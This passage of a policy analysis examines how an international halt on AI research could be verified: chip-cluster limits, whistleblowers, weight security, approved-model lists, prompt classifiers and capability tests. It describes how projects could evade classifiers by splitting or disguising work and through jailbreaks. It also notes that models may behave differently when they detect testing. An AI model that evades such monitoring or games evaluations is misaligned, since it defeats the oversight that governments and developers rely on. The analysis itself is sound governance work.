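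These are one government's accusations against foreign competitors. If they are right, they weaken Buck Shlegeris's argument that the small gap between open and closed models suggests the leading companies have few algorithmic secrets. A company that trains on a leader's outputs can keep up without learning the leader's methods. How far open-weight models lag would then depend partly on whether the leaders keep selling access to better models. After a halt there would be no better models to imitate, so distillation could help outsiders reach the old frontier but not pass it.

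### What the 16-chip limit allows

The draft agreement requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half speed with 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach its ban at 10^24.

The draft limits further training of existing models more tightly, to 10^23 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 73 days. So many model weights are already public that governments can't realistically stop people from running these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent anyone from changing them very much.

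The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Few private individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding clusters below 100 may become quite difficult. They say the limit might have to fall to eight, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

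All of this arithmetic is about training. If a project uses its chips to run AI researchers, the number of agents also matters. Published figures allow a rough estimate of that number for Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token.

Stored at one byte each, Ergo's weights take up 1,100 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. That leaves 180 gigabytes for the text the agents are working on, which is enough for 45 agents if each needs four gigabytes.

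Memory limits 16 H100s to 45 agents, although the chips are fast enough to run more. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP, and 16 H100s can perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At 10 percent of that speed, they would produce about 14,400 tokens a second, enough for 288 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. With the memory limit, a thousand H100s in groups of 16 would run about 2,800 agents.

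The memory per agent, the writing speed and the 10 percent are assumptions, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. It also depends heavily on the model, since a smaller model allows more agents but makes each one less capable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist worldwide, but this is an upper bound that assumes models that take little compute to run.

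Forty-five agents working around the clock work 7,560 hours a week, the same as 189 people working 40 hours each. An agent's hour may be worth much less than an expert's, and an agent spends some of it waiting for results. But the Claude agents that worked on weak supervision for Anthropic needed only 800 combined hours, which 45 agents would complete in under 18 hours. Ergo's benchmark score is about the same as Claude Fable 5's, which was released after that project.

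Anthropic's agents also had chips for their experiments, but here the agents fill the whole cluster. If the project stored each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, the model and about 22 agents would fit on eight chips, leaving the other eight for experiments. About half of the pretraining innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight chips. The 16-chip limit could therefore permit a small automated laboratory, though not one that could train a large model of its own.

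Newer chips loosen the limit. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The draft limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which should offset some of this gain.

### Which ways of finding a project rely on people

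Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking or supporting a research ban. He groups them by target: eight for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for the use of declared chips and three for preventing the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. The table instead sorts them by what each one relies on.

| Works through | Mechanisms | Total | Aimed at covert projects |
|---|---|---|---|
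| People | Whistleblowers; interviews; lie detection; sting operations; leaders' public insistence on compliance; statements signed by several employees; education of researchers | 7 | 5 |
| Declared organisations | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces; registration of research plans; review before publication; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities | 8 | 0 |
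| Chips | Monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of what models are used for; classification of chip activity; limits on which models a chip may run | 7 | 0 |
| People, records and equipment together | Intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; search warrants and inspections | 3 | 3 |
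| Models, methods and data | Stopping the development of AI-R&D-capable models; stopping their spread; keeping algorithms and data from spreading | 3 | 0 |

Some mechanisms could go in more than one row. Sting operations, for instance, could catch chip owners willing to supply a secret project as well as researchers willing to join one. The entry for chips is zero because Scher leaves the problem of finding hidden chips to other work, including the draft agreement, and his own chip mechanisms mostly apply to hardware that inspectors already know about.

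Five of the eight mechanisms for detecting covert projects depend on people who might talk, refuse an order or accept a fake job offer. Scher models payments to whistleblowers on an American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question staff at a facility. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable, but he thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

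Intelligence agencies can use other sources, such as intercepted communications and financial records that reveal hiring or chip rentals. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that whistleblowers and interviews would likely help check many kinds of claim.

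### When fewer people know

A simple calculation shows how much a small staff could weaken whistleblowing. Suppose each person in a secret project independently has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 percent, a project with 180 people, about the size of the contributor lists for the three Chinese models, has an 84 percent chance of exposure within a year. With 20 people the chance is 18 percent, and with five it is 5 percent. For a project of 20 to face the same risk as one of 180, each member would have to be almost nine times as likely to report it.

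The 1 percent figure is invented, and people in a real project don't decide independently. A small project can choose its most loyal candidates, which lowers the risk further. But each person in a small team probably knows more about the whole project and could give investigators better evidence. The chance of exposure also grows over time, and for the project with 20 people it would reach 63 percent over five years.

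Interviews also lose value when a project has hired none of the known experts, because the experts can all truthfully deny working for it and would pass even an accurate lie detector test. Monitoring their employment wouldn't reveal the project either. Sting operations against researchers work only if people expect secret projects to recruit, so they would catch fewer violators once projects no longer needed experts, though stings against chip sellers would still work.

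Established companies would lose witnesses too. Scher proposes having five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. If models did most of the work, those employees might sign in good faith without knowing what a few colleagues had told the models to do. But inspectors can also examine a declared company's records, code and monitored chips, so they depend less on its staff to expose a violation.

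Hardware still needs people to look after it. Scher and colleagues point out that data centres involve operators, cooling technicians and equipment vendors as well as AI researchers. A technician who doesn't know what the chips are computing could still expose a secret project, because under the draft an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is itself a violation. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would therefore remain useful after automation, provided that they cover electricians and suppliers as well as scientists.

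This helps most against a state programme with thousands of chips, which needs many such workers, whereas a rogue group with 16 chips might need none.

### The traces that remain

Scher and colleagues use their own judgement, rather than tests, to rate how useful different sources would be to foreign governments looking for clusters of various sizes.

| Source | Very useful down to | Somewhat useful down to |
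|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Physical inspections | 100 | 16 |
| Sales and supply records | 16 | 16 |
| Monitoring of black markets | 16 | 16 |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | 16 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | No size | 16 |

An H100 GPU draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. A site of that size usually has a substation and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, and at that size the highest-rated sources of evidence are purchases and people.

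Governments could look for secret chip purchases by comparing the clusters that owners declare with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a hidden data centre may be hard to find once it has them.

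Sales records already have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At the mid-2025 price, that would buy about 96,000 H100s, enough for 6,000 clusters of 16. Most smuggled chips probably end up in ordinary commercial use, but an investigator could not trace any of them from the sales records.

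A government that suspects a particular site could ask for an inspection. Under the draft, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year. Twenty might be enough to check suspicious buildings with large power supplies, but far too few to search through small clusters.

The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher's later paper suggests warrants from an international judge, or a right of inspection that the host can't refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains such a right, though no country has ever used it.

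The draft's timetable for finding clusters is also based on the assumption that the main danger is a large training run. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100 and above 16 within two years. Clusters of those sizes would need about 1.2, 12, 117 and 731 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run, so authorities that met the deadlines would find each cluster at about the time it could finish such a run, or slightly before. A project running research agents could do harm without finishing a large training run. Agents on 16 hidden chips could work for up to two years before the deadline, and any method they discovered would remain usable after authorities seized the chips.

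A small project would usually need a bigger cluster to benefit from a new method at scale. Scher therefore especially values inspecting the training code used on monitored clusters, which under most plausible regimes include all the largest ones. An unfamiliar method there would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. Such inspections would seriously hinder rogue researchers with 16 chips. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could apply its discoveries without using a monitored cluster, but its data centre would be large enough to find through satellite images and power records.

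## Can capable models and chips be controlled better than people?

A regime that can't rely on watching experts can still try to control the weights of capable models and the chips that run them. It can try to stop weights from spreading, limit which models a chip will run, check what people ask models to do, or keep models from becoming good at AI research. Some of these controls could work well inside a monitored data centre, but very few do anything about a copied model running on 16 hidden chips.

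### Guarding the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND define five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking institutions |
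| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the best of those institutions |

To move up the levels, a developer keeps fewer copies of the weights, gives fewer people access to them, and hardens the software through which staff and customers use the model. It can also cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file would take just over nine days to steal, which gives the developer time to notice. But the cap has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second, and a thief who took over that whole connection could copy the file in under three days. Tight limits on access also slow the researchers who work with the weights every day.

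The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers across the industry have strong enough security that even a leading state would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendation alone, but it promises "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers and complete logs of its critical development work. Since the company was still planning that research in July 2026, it probably couldn't yet keep those attackers out.

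The same policy bases the required security on the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, so developers inside one would not have to guard against each other. A halt that bound the United States and China would therefore, at least formally, remove two very capable hacking powers from the attackers that developers must guard against. Neither government would be wise to rely on this, because a government that meant to cheat would want the very model weights being protected.

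Security also cannot contain weights that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open. A regime could still ban further releases. Scher points to a precedent from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 states, added "intrusion software" to its list of controlled goods.

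### Keeping the best models in-house

A developer can also keep a research-capable model for its own staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. When asked a looser question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

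Their most common reason was competition, since a company that sells a research-capable model helps its rivals catch up. Ten participants mentioned scarce compute. One of them thought that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that compute to the public would be a poor use of chips. Six mentioned misuse or copying. Another participant expected companies to keep the full model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it.

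On the other side, ten participants thought that companies would need the revenue. Their view has some support so far. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 although it rates the model High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High is not the top of OpenAI's scale, and the company may treat a stronger model differently. But a regime that relied on commercial self-interest to keep research-capable models off the market would already have failed to stop this release.

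Withholding a model also has a downside for safety. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could use withheld models to speed up their own research while reducing human researchers' involvement and oversight, and that the rules on internal use probably have gaps. Outsiders would also know less about what the models could do. A company that withholds a model may therefore slow its imitators while speeding itself up. That would help somewhat if a regime wants one supervised project, but not if it wants a halt. The law on internal use is unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that some provisions of the European Union's AI Act seem to cover internal use in general, while others seem to cover only AI R&D.

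### Why training is easier to check than research

Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. This is because an inspector can learn more about model creation from measurements alone.

When several groups of chips train one model, they have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model the size of Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, that is about 2.2 terabytes per step at two bytes per weight. Over a cable that carries one gigabit a second, each exchange would take almost five hours, and a run of 10,000 steps would take more than five years. Groups that only run the finished model can work separately and send out only text. An inspector who fits slow cables between the groups can therefore make a large training run impractical without disrupting ordinary use. The draft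 agreement also allows inspectors to use cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results.

These checks have weaknesses. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, cut the communication between groups about 500-fold in experiments on small models. If it worked as well on a model of Ergo's size, the exchanges in that five-year run would take about four days. This is why the draft restricts research on distributed training. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because chips spend much of their time running the model's attempts at problems, which is inference.

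Research by an existing model has no such signature. An agent that fixes a bank's payment software and an agent that fixes a training program put much the same load on the same chips. Only the text differs, so a person or program has to read it. Scher and colleagues therefore expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training. Their draft mostly omits controls on inference because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by being run. They warned that delay would make the checks harder, more expensive and perhaps impossible.

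Their assumption quickly became outdated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. People still set the direction of this work, but a regime that began now could not safely treat running existing models as harmless. Article VII of the draft requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't verify how they are used.

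### Chips that run only approved models

The authority could avoid reading everything by deciding in advance which models may run. Before loading a model, a chip could compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights and compare it with a list the authority has signed. The authority would not need to see the weights each time, because the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about them.

The list could name forbidden models or permitted ones. A list of forbidden models is easy to defeat, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Scher leans towards a list of permitted models because nobody can reliably rule out that an unlisted model is able to do research. But under such a list, any business that adapted a model to its own documents would need a new approval, because adapting the model creates a new file. Allowing all models below a certain size would be less trouble, but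 small models keep getting better.

Current chips can't do this securely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that on-chip controls able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. They hope that engineers could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years, if governments were already tracking those chips. The closest precedent, the digital rights management that film and music companies use to prevent copying, has a poor record. The comparison may be too pessimistic for a large data centre, where inspectors can visit the machines, since film pirates could work on their players at home for as long as they liked.

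A fingerprint also can't show how people use the file it identifies. Much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model, which gives it tools, keeps its notes and divides work among copies. Someone could write better software for a model a year after its approval and have it do research that testers couldn't get it to do.

### Reading what people ask models to do

The remaining option on monitored chips is to have a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, check every prompt, tool call and answer for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to catch other forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be only slightly difficult to add AI research to the forbidden uses, but very difficult to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifier covers everything.

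The first part seems optimistic, because a great many customers have an innocent reason to speed up code for a graphics chip or clean a large set of text, while few have one for asking how to make a pathogen more contagious. The draft defines restricted research mainly by its effect on general capabilities, and that effect may not be visible in any one request. A project could also split its work into ordinary-looking pieces or disguise it, much as users already trick classifiers with jailbreaks.

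False alarms would be a problem even with a good classifier. Suppose monitored chips handle 10 million sessions a day, and ten of those sessions are forbidden research. A classifier that catches 95 percent of forbidden sessions and wrongly flags one permitted session in a thousand would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to find nine or ten real cases. These numbers are invented, but forbidden research would surely be rare. Inspectors would do better to look for accounts that set off alarms repeatedly, since a serious project needs thousands of sessions. But the researchers could spread their work over many accounts.

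Monitoring also uses compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent. OpenAI was responding to its Astra model's hacking ability, so a classifier for AI research might need more or less. Adding a fifth to the compute needed for every use of AI would be a heavy burden, but a much smaller one than switching the chips off.

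None of this works on an unmonitored cluster. Scher says classification would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters in the world, because running a model takes few chips. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and a cluster that size could run dozens of agents. A classifier would mostly catch people who didn't have access to an unmonitored cluster.

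### Making models bad at AI research

If a model can't do AI research, it matters much less who holds a copy or where it runs. Scher gives the example of a rule that caps code at 5 percent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI R&D. Developers could also try to remove the skill after training (called unlearning) or train the model to refuse AI research tasks.

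Refusals are the weakest of these once outsiders have the weights, because they can train the model to stop refusing. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, without harming the models' other abilities. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

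AI research would be much harder to remove from a model's training data than dangerous virology, which is a small, fairly separate body of text. Machine learning engineers mostly use ordinary programming, statistics and mathematics. If a developer deleted every paper on training methods, the model could still program well, and a user could paste the papers into a prompt. Removing the programming text too would probably work better, but the model would lose an ability that many customers pay for. Companies would resist this more than almost any other control, and whoever imposed it would have to be very sure of the danger.

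Inspectors would also need proof of what went into the training data. Scher cites methods from 2023 for checking this, but says they need more work before anyone could use them in an agreement.

### What tests can't show

Every control that sorts models into safe and dangerous ones depends on testing. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because the next person may have a better prompt, better tools or the money to train the model further. Scher, citing Barnett and Thiergart (2024), says that putting an upper bound on a model's capabilities is not currently feasible.

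Testers can miss a capability by chance. If a model fails a research task 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, 230 attempts would have a 90 percent chance of producing at least one success. For a task with an automatic scoring program, that many attempts may cost very little. The 1 percent limit also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used.

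Models can also increasingly tell when someone is testing them and might then behave differently, so Scher treats test results as a reason to investigate and never as proof. Tests could still be useful for this because no model should improve much under a halt, and an unexplained jump in scores would suggest that somebody had broken the rules.

It also matters who runs the tests. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but OpenAI's report on the model named no outside group that evaluated it for self-improvement. A foreign government has little reason to trust a developer's finding that its own model falls short of a threshold, especially when a different finding would delay a product.

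### The thresholds that companies have set

The leading American developers have written policies on AI R&D. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. The discussion below uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | AI research threshold | What it is meant to trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | A strong case that neither users, thieves nor insiders could cause a catastrophe, as a recommendation to the industry |
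| OpenAI, High | AI gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, for example by a superhuman research-scientist agent | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could fully automate any team working on algorithms at comparable cost | Stronger security and a review of the risks |

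In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, if better methods and more compute normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling would make it 81 times as effective, equal to two years of normal progress in one. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below double. The critique of OpenAI's framework similarly objects to the term "superhuman", because models already outperform people on some narrow research tasks and the framework doesn't define what more a model must do to qualify.

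These thresholds also measure the wrong thing for an exclusive regime. Most of them measure how much a model helps a company that already has hundreds of experts, but a regime needs to know what a competent group without experts could do with the model. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons measures almost exactly that. A model reaches it by letting a well-funded team with recent doctorates do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A similar threshold for AI research would be more useful to a regime than any in the table, but testing it would require the experiment with novices that nobody has published.

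The policies are also largely voluntary. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still says it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence of a lead over its rivals. GovAI notes that such frameworks have nonetheless formed a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a control regime would not have to start from nothing.

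### Rules and bills of late 2026

Governments have so far done more to control chips than models. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese laboratories could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

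That forecast bears on whether to control chips or people, because Moonshot estimates that it would move at half the speed even with all its researchers. The forecast comes from a company with a stake in the issue, and it concerns large models. It provides little evidence about what a small group could do with weights that Moonshot has already published.

On 16 October, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft would therefore restrict the export of some closed models'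 weights, but distillation would still be possible and open releases would be fairly easy. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, stricter licensing for open-source exports might do more to keep research-capable weights from spreading than any security measures American companies take.

In Washington, the SAFE AI Act is still only a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could reduce the secrecy around internal use. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and models could be much more capable by then. If the chip-time score of the best models on TasteVal kept doubling every three months, it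 would rise 64-fold in that time, though the trend may well slow.

The American rule and the Chinese draft, like the travel limits on Chinese engineers, are meant to protect national advantages, not to bring about a halt. But the rule and the draft show that governments are prepared to license remote use of chips and to treat a model as an export, and an agreement could build on that.

### People, models and chips compared

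| | Frontier researchers | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | Perhaps tens of thousands | As many copies as anyone wants | Millions, from a few makers |
| Time to produce one more | Years of study and practice | About two hours for a terabyte at one gigabit a second | Months, in a handful of factories |
| What gives them away | Jobs, travel, colleagues | Almost nothing | Sales records, and power and heat at large sites |
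| If one escapes | One person's know-how goes with them | Nobody can recall the copies | An inspector who finds it can seize it |
| Whom controls affect | Thousands of people, deeply | Developers and users of open models | Everyone who uses AI, if inspectors read the work |

Chips are easier to control than people or model weights because their production depends on a few companies. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to manufacture them. Weights have no such bottleneck, and neither do people, who can learn machine learning at any good university. Chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, so a regime that controlled production would gradually gain control of the chips in use.

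Weights are easy to guard only while there are few copies. Before release, a developer can keep a model on a small number of machines and know who has accessed it. After release or theft, weights are harder to control than people in almost every respect. A researcher who defects can work perhaps 60 hours a week, has a family and a reputation to lose, and may come home. A copied model can run without rest, and a thousand copies are as easy to make as one if there are enough chips to run them. Punishment can't deter the model, though it can deter whoever runs it.

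One advantage of controlling models is that an inspector can keep a copy, test it thousands of times and alter it, none of which anyone could do to a researcher. Scher also argues, citing Mark and Scher (2025), that monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is convincing for controls on the model itself, because nobody loses any freedom when a developer filters training data or an inspector reads the log of an agent that works alone.

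Controls on researchers conflict with their rights to speak, travel, work and have privacy. American law has never fully settled how far the government can restrict speech, even about nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act treats weapons design information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from describing the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether stopping publication was constitutional.

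But controls on models affect people too. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech, and a developer could argue that it also protects publishing model weights. A government that seized chips might owe their owners compensation. Above all, a classifier on every prompt would scan what people write to AI systems about their health, work and marriages. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Interviewing 20,000 researchers would seriously intrude on each of them, but it would affect far fewer people.

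How much worse the classifier is depends on its design. Scher wants automated checks that pass a case to a human only when they find something relevant to the agreement, and he warns that governments could misuse badly protected mechanisms for surveillance or repression. A control regime could also limit monitoring to large customers who run many agents at once. That would reduce coverage, but everyday chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe, isn't automated AI research.

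On this comparison, chips are a better target than people wherever a project needs a large cluster, and unreleased weights are a better target than either if security is good enough. Controlling chips or weights loses this advantage once a small group already has capable weights. The group doesn't need the experts a register would list, its chips aren't bound by an approved list, and no classifier monitors its work. The only model or chip controls that would have stopped it are those applied while the model was still in training or before its weights left the developer.

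## What reasons to watch or restrict people remain?

The argument that controls on researchers become obsolete depends on outsiders having a model that can do AI R&D. If a regime keeps such models from them, they need human experts again, so watching those experts matters again. Controls on researchers can therefore achieve more when the regime controls models well.

The table compares four outsiders, all of whom have enough chips.

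| The outsider has | What it could do | What controls on researchers achieve | What controls on models achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model and experts | Leave most of the work to the model and use experts for direction | May expose the project, or keep further experts away | Nothing against the model it has, but can keep better ones from it |
| A capable model, no experts | Rebuild known methods, and go beyond them slowly | Keep away people who would speed it up | The same |
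| Experts, no capable model | Research at roughly human speed, with some help from weaker models | Can expose or break up a team that is hard to replace | Stop it from multiplying its experts with copies of a model |
| Neither | Run and adapt weaker models that anyone can download | Block one of its two ways forward | Block the other |

Scher calls preventing the development of capable models a first line of defence and preventing their spread a second. Controls on researchers are a poor backup for either, because they lose most of their effect once a capable model gets out.

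Suppose a regime has probability *m* of denying a particular outsider capable weights and probability *e* of denying it enough experts. If the outsider can make progress with either, the regime stops it only when both controls hold. If the controls are independent, the probability that both hold is *m* × *e*. When *m* is 0.9, raising *e* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of stopping the outsider from 18 to 72 percent. When *m* is 0.1, the same increase in *e* raises that chance only from 2 to 8 percent.

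These numbers are invented, and real outsiders differ a great deal. The United States and China already employ many experts, so *e* is close to zero for a covert programme run by either government. At most, controls on researchers can help expose such a programme. They could do more to stop a company, a rogue group or a state with few experts of its own.

The reply also holds only for a limited time. Open-weight models have recently been about three to seven months behind the best public ones, so unless governments stop open releases, *m* could fall to zero within a year of a company first selling a capable model. A single leak could also reduce *m* to zero.

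Controls on researchers also have to become stricter as models improve, because a secret project then needs fewer experts. Suppose 20,000 people could do frontier research and the controls keep 99.9 percent of them out of secret projects. The remaining 20 are too few for a project that needs 180 experts, but enough for one that needs ten because models do the rest of the work.

### What an expert adds to a capable model

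An outsider with a capable model might still want an expert, because models have so far been worse than people at choosing research directions and at recognising results that are due to chance. Keeping experts away would then make the project take longer and use more chips.

Some of the missing skill is common, though. Experimental scientists routinely measure how much a result varies by chance before trusting it. A project could hire a good statistician to do this, and no register of AI researchers would include that person. People with experience of very large training runs are much harder to find.

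Those people are worth watching for as long as models lack their judgement. But they matter mostly to projects with thousands of chips, since a group with 16 chips can't do a very large run even with their advice.

### New approaches that need few chips

Scher and colleagues mention several possible routes to superintelligence outside deep learning: connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring), other brain-inspired designs, fast genetic algorithms, and the older approach of programming machines with explicit symbols and rules. Today's models need much more data to learn than a person does, and Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that far more efficient methods exist. Such a project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Chip controls would miss it, and a team that small would be unlikely to produce a whistleblower.

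This is a good reason to think chip controls are not enough, but a weaker reason to watch AI researchers. Such a discovery might come from a neuroscientist or mathematician who has never worked for an AI company, so monitoring where former frontier staff work could miss them. The danger is also speculative. The human brain shows that learning from little data is possible, but not that a small group could work out how to do it. Researchers have pursued several of these approaches for decades without matching deep learning.

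Automation could weaken this reason too. If an idea takes few resources to test, a model can test many versions of it, so an outsider with a capable model wouldn't need the unusual person. Models have shown little sign of inventing new methods so far, though the experts in TasteVal didn't invent any either.

A regime could look for such work without following individuals. Scher expects that some people who defy a ban, perhaps for ideological reasons, would publish their findings or organise events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses open scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and a regime could do the same for AI. Someone who accidentally makes a dangerous discovery could report it through the secure channel in Article IX of the draft agreement, but would have to trust the officials who receive the report.

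### Insiders who take secrets out

Controls on models depend on the people who handle them. The best-documented recent case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information, which prosecutors said included chip blueprints and covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models.

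Prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Justice Department is appealing that decision. The judge upheld the theft convictions, which each carry up to ten years in prison, but Ding received 12 months in total, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies, including one that Ding had founded. The department said Ding had claimed the company could replicate Google's infrastructure.

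Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If a feeble effort could get thousands of pages out of Google, a careful one might well have succeeded unnoticed. The material Ding took would also be useful to someone who had only a model's weights.

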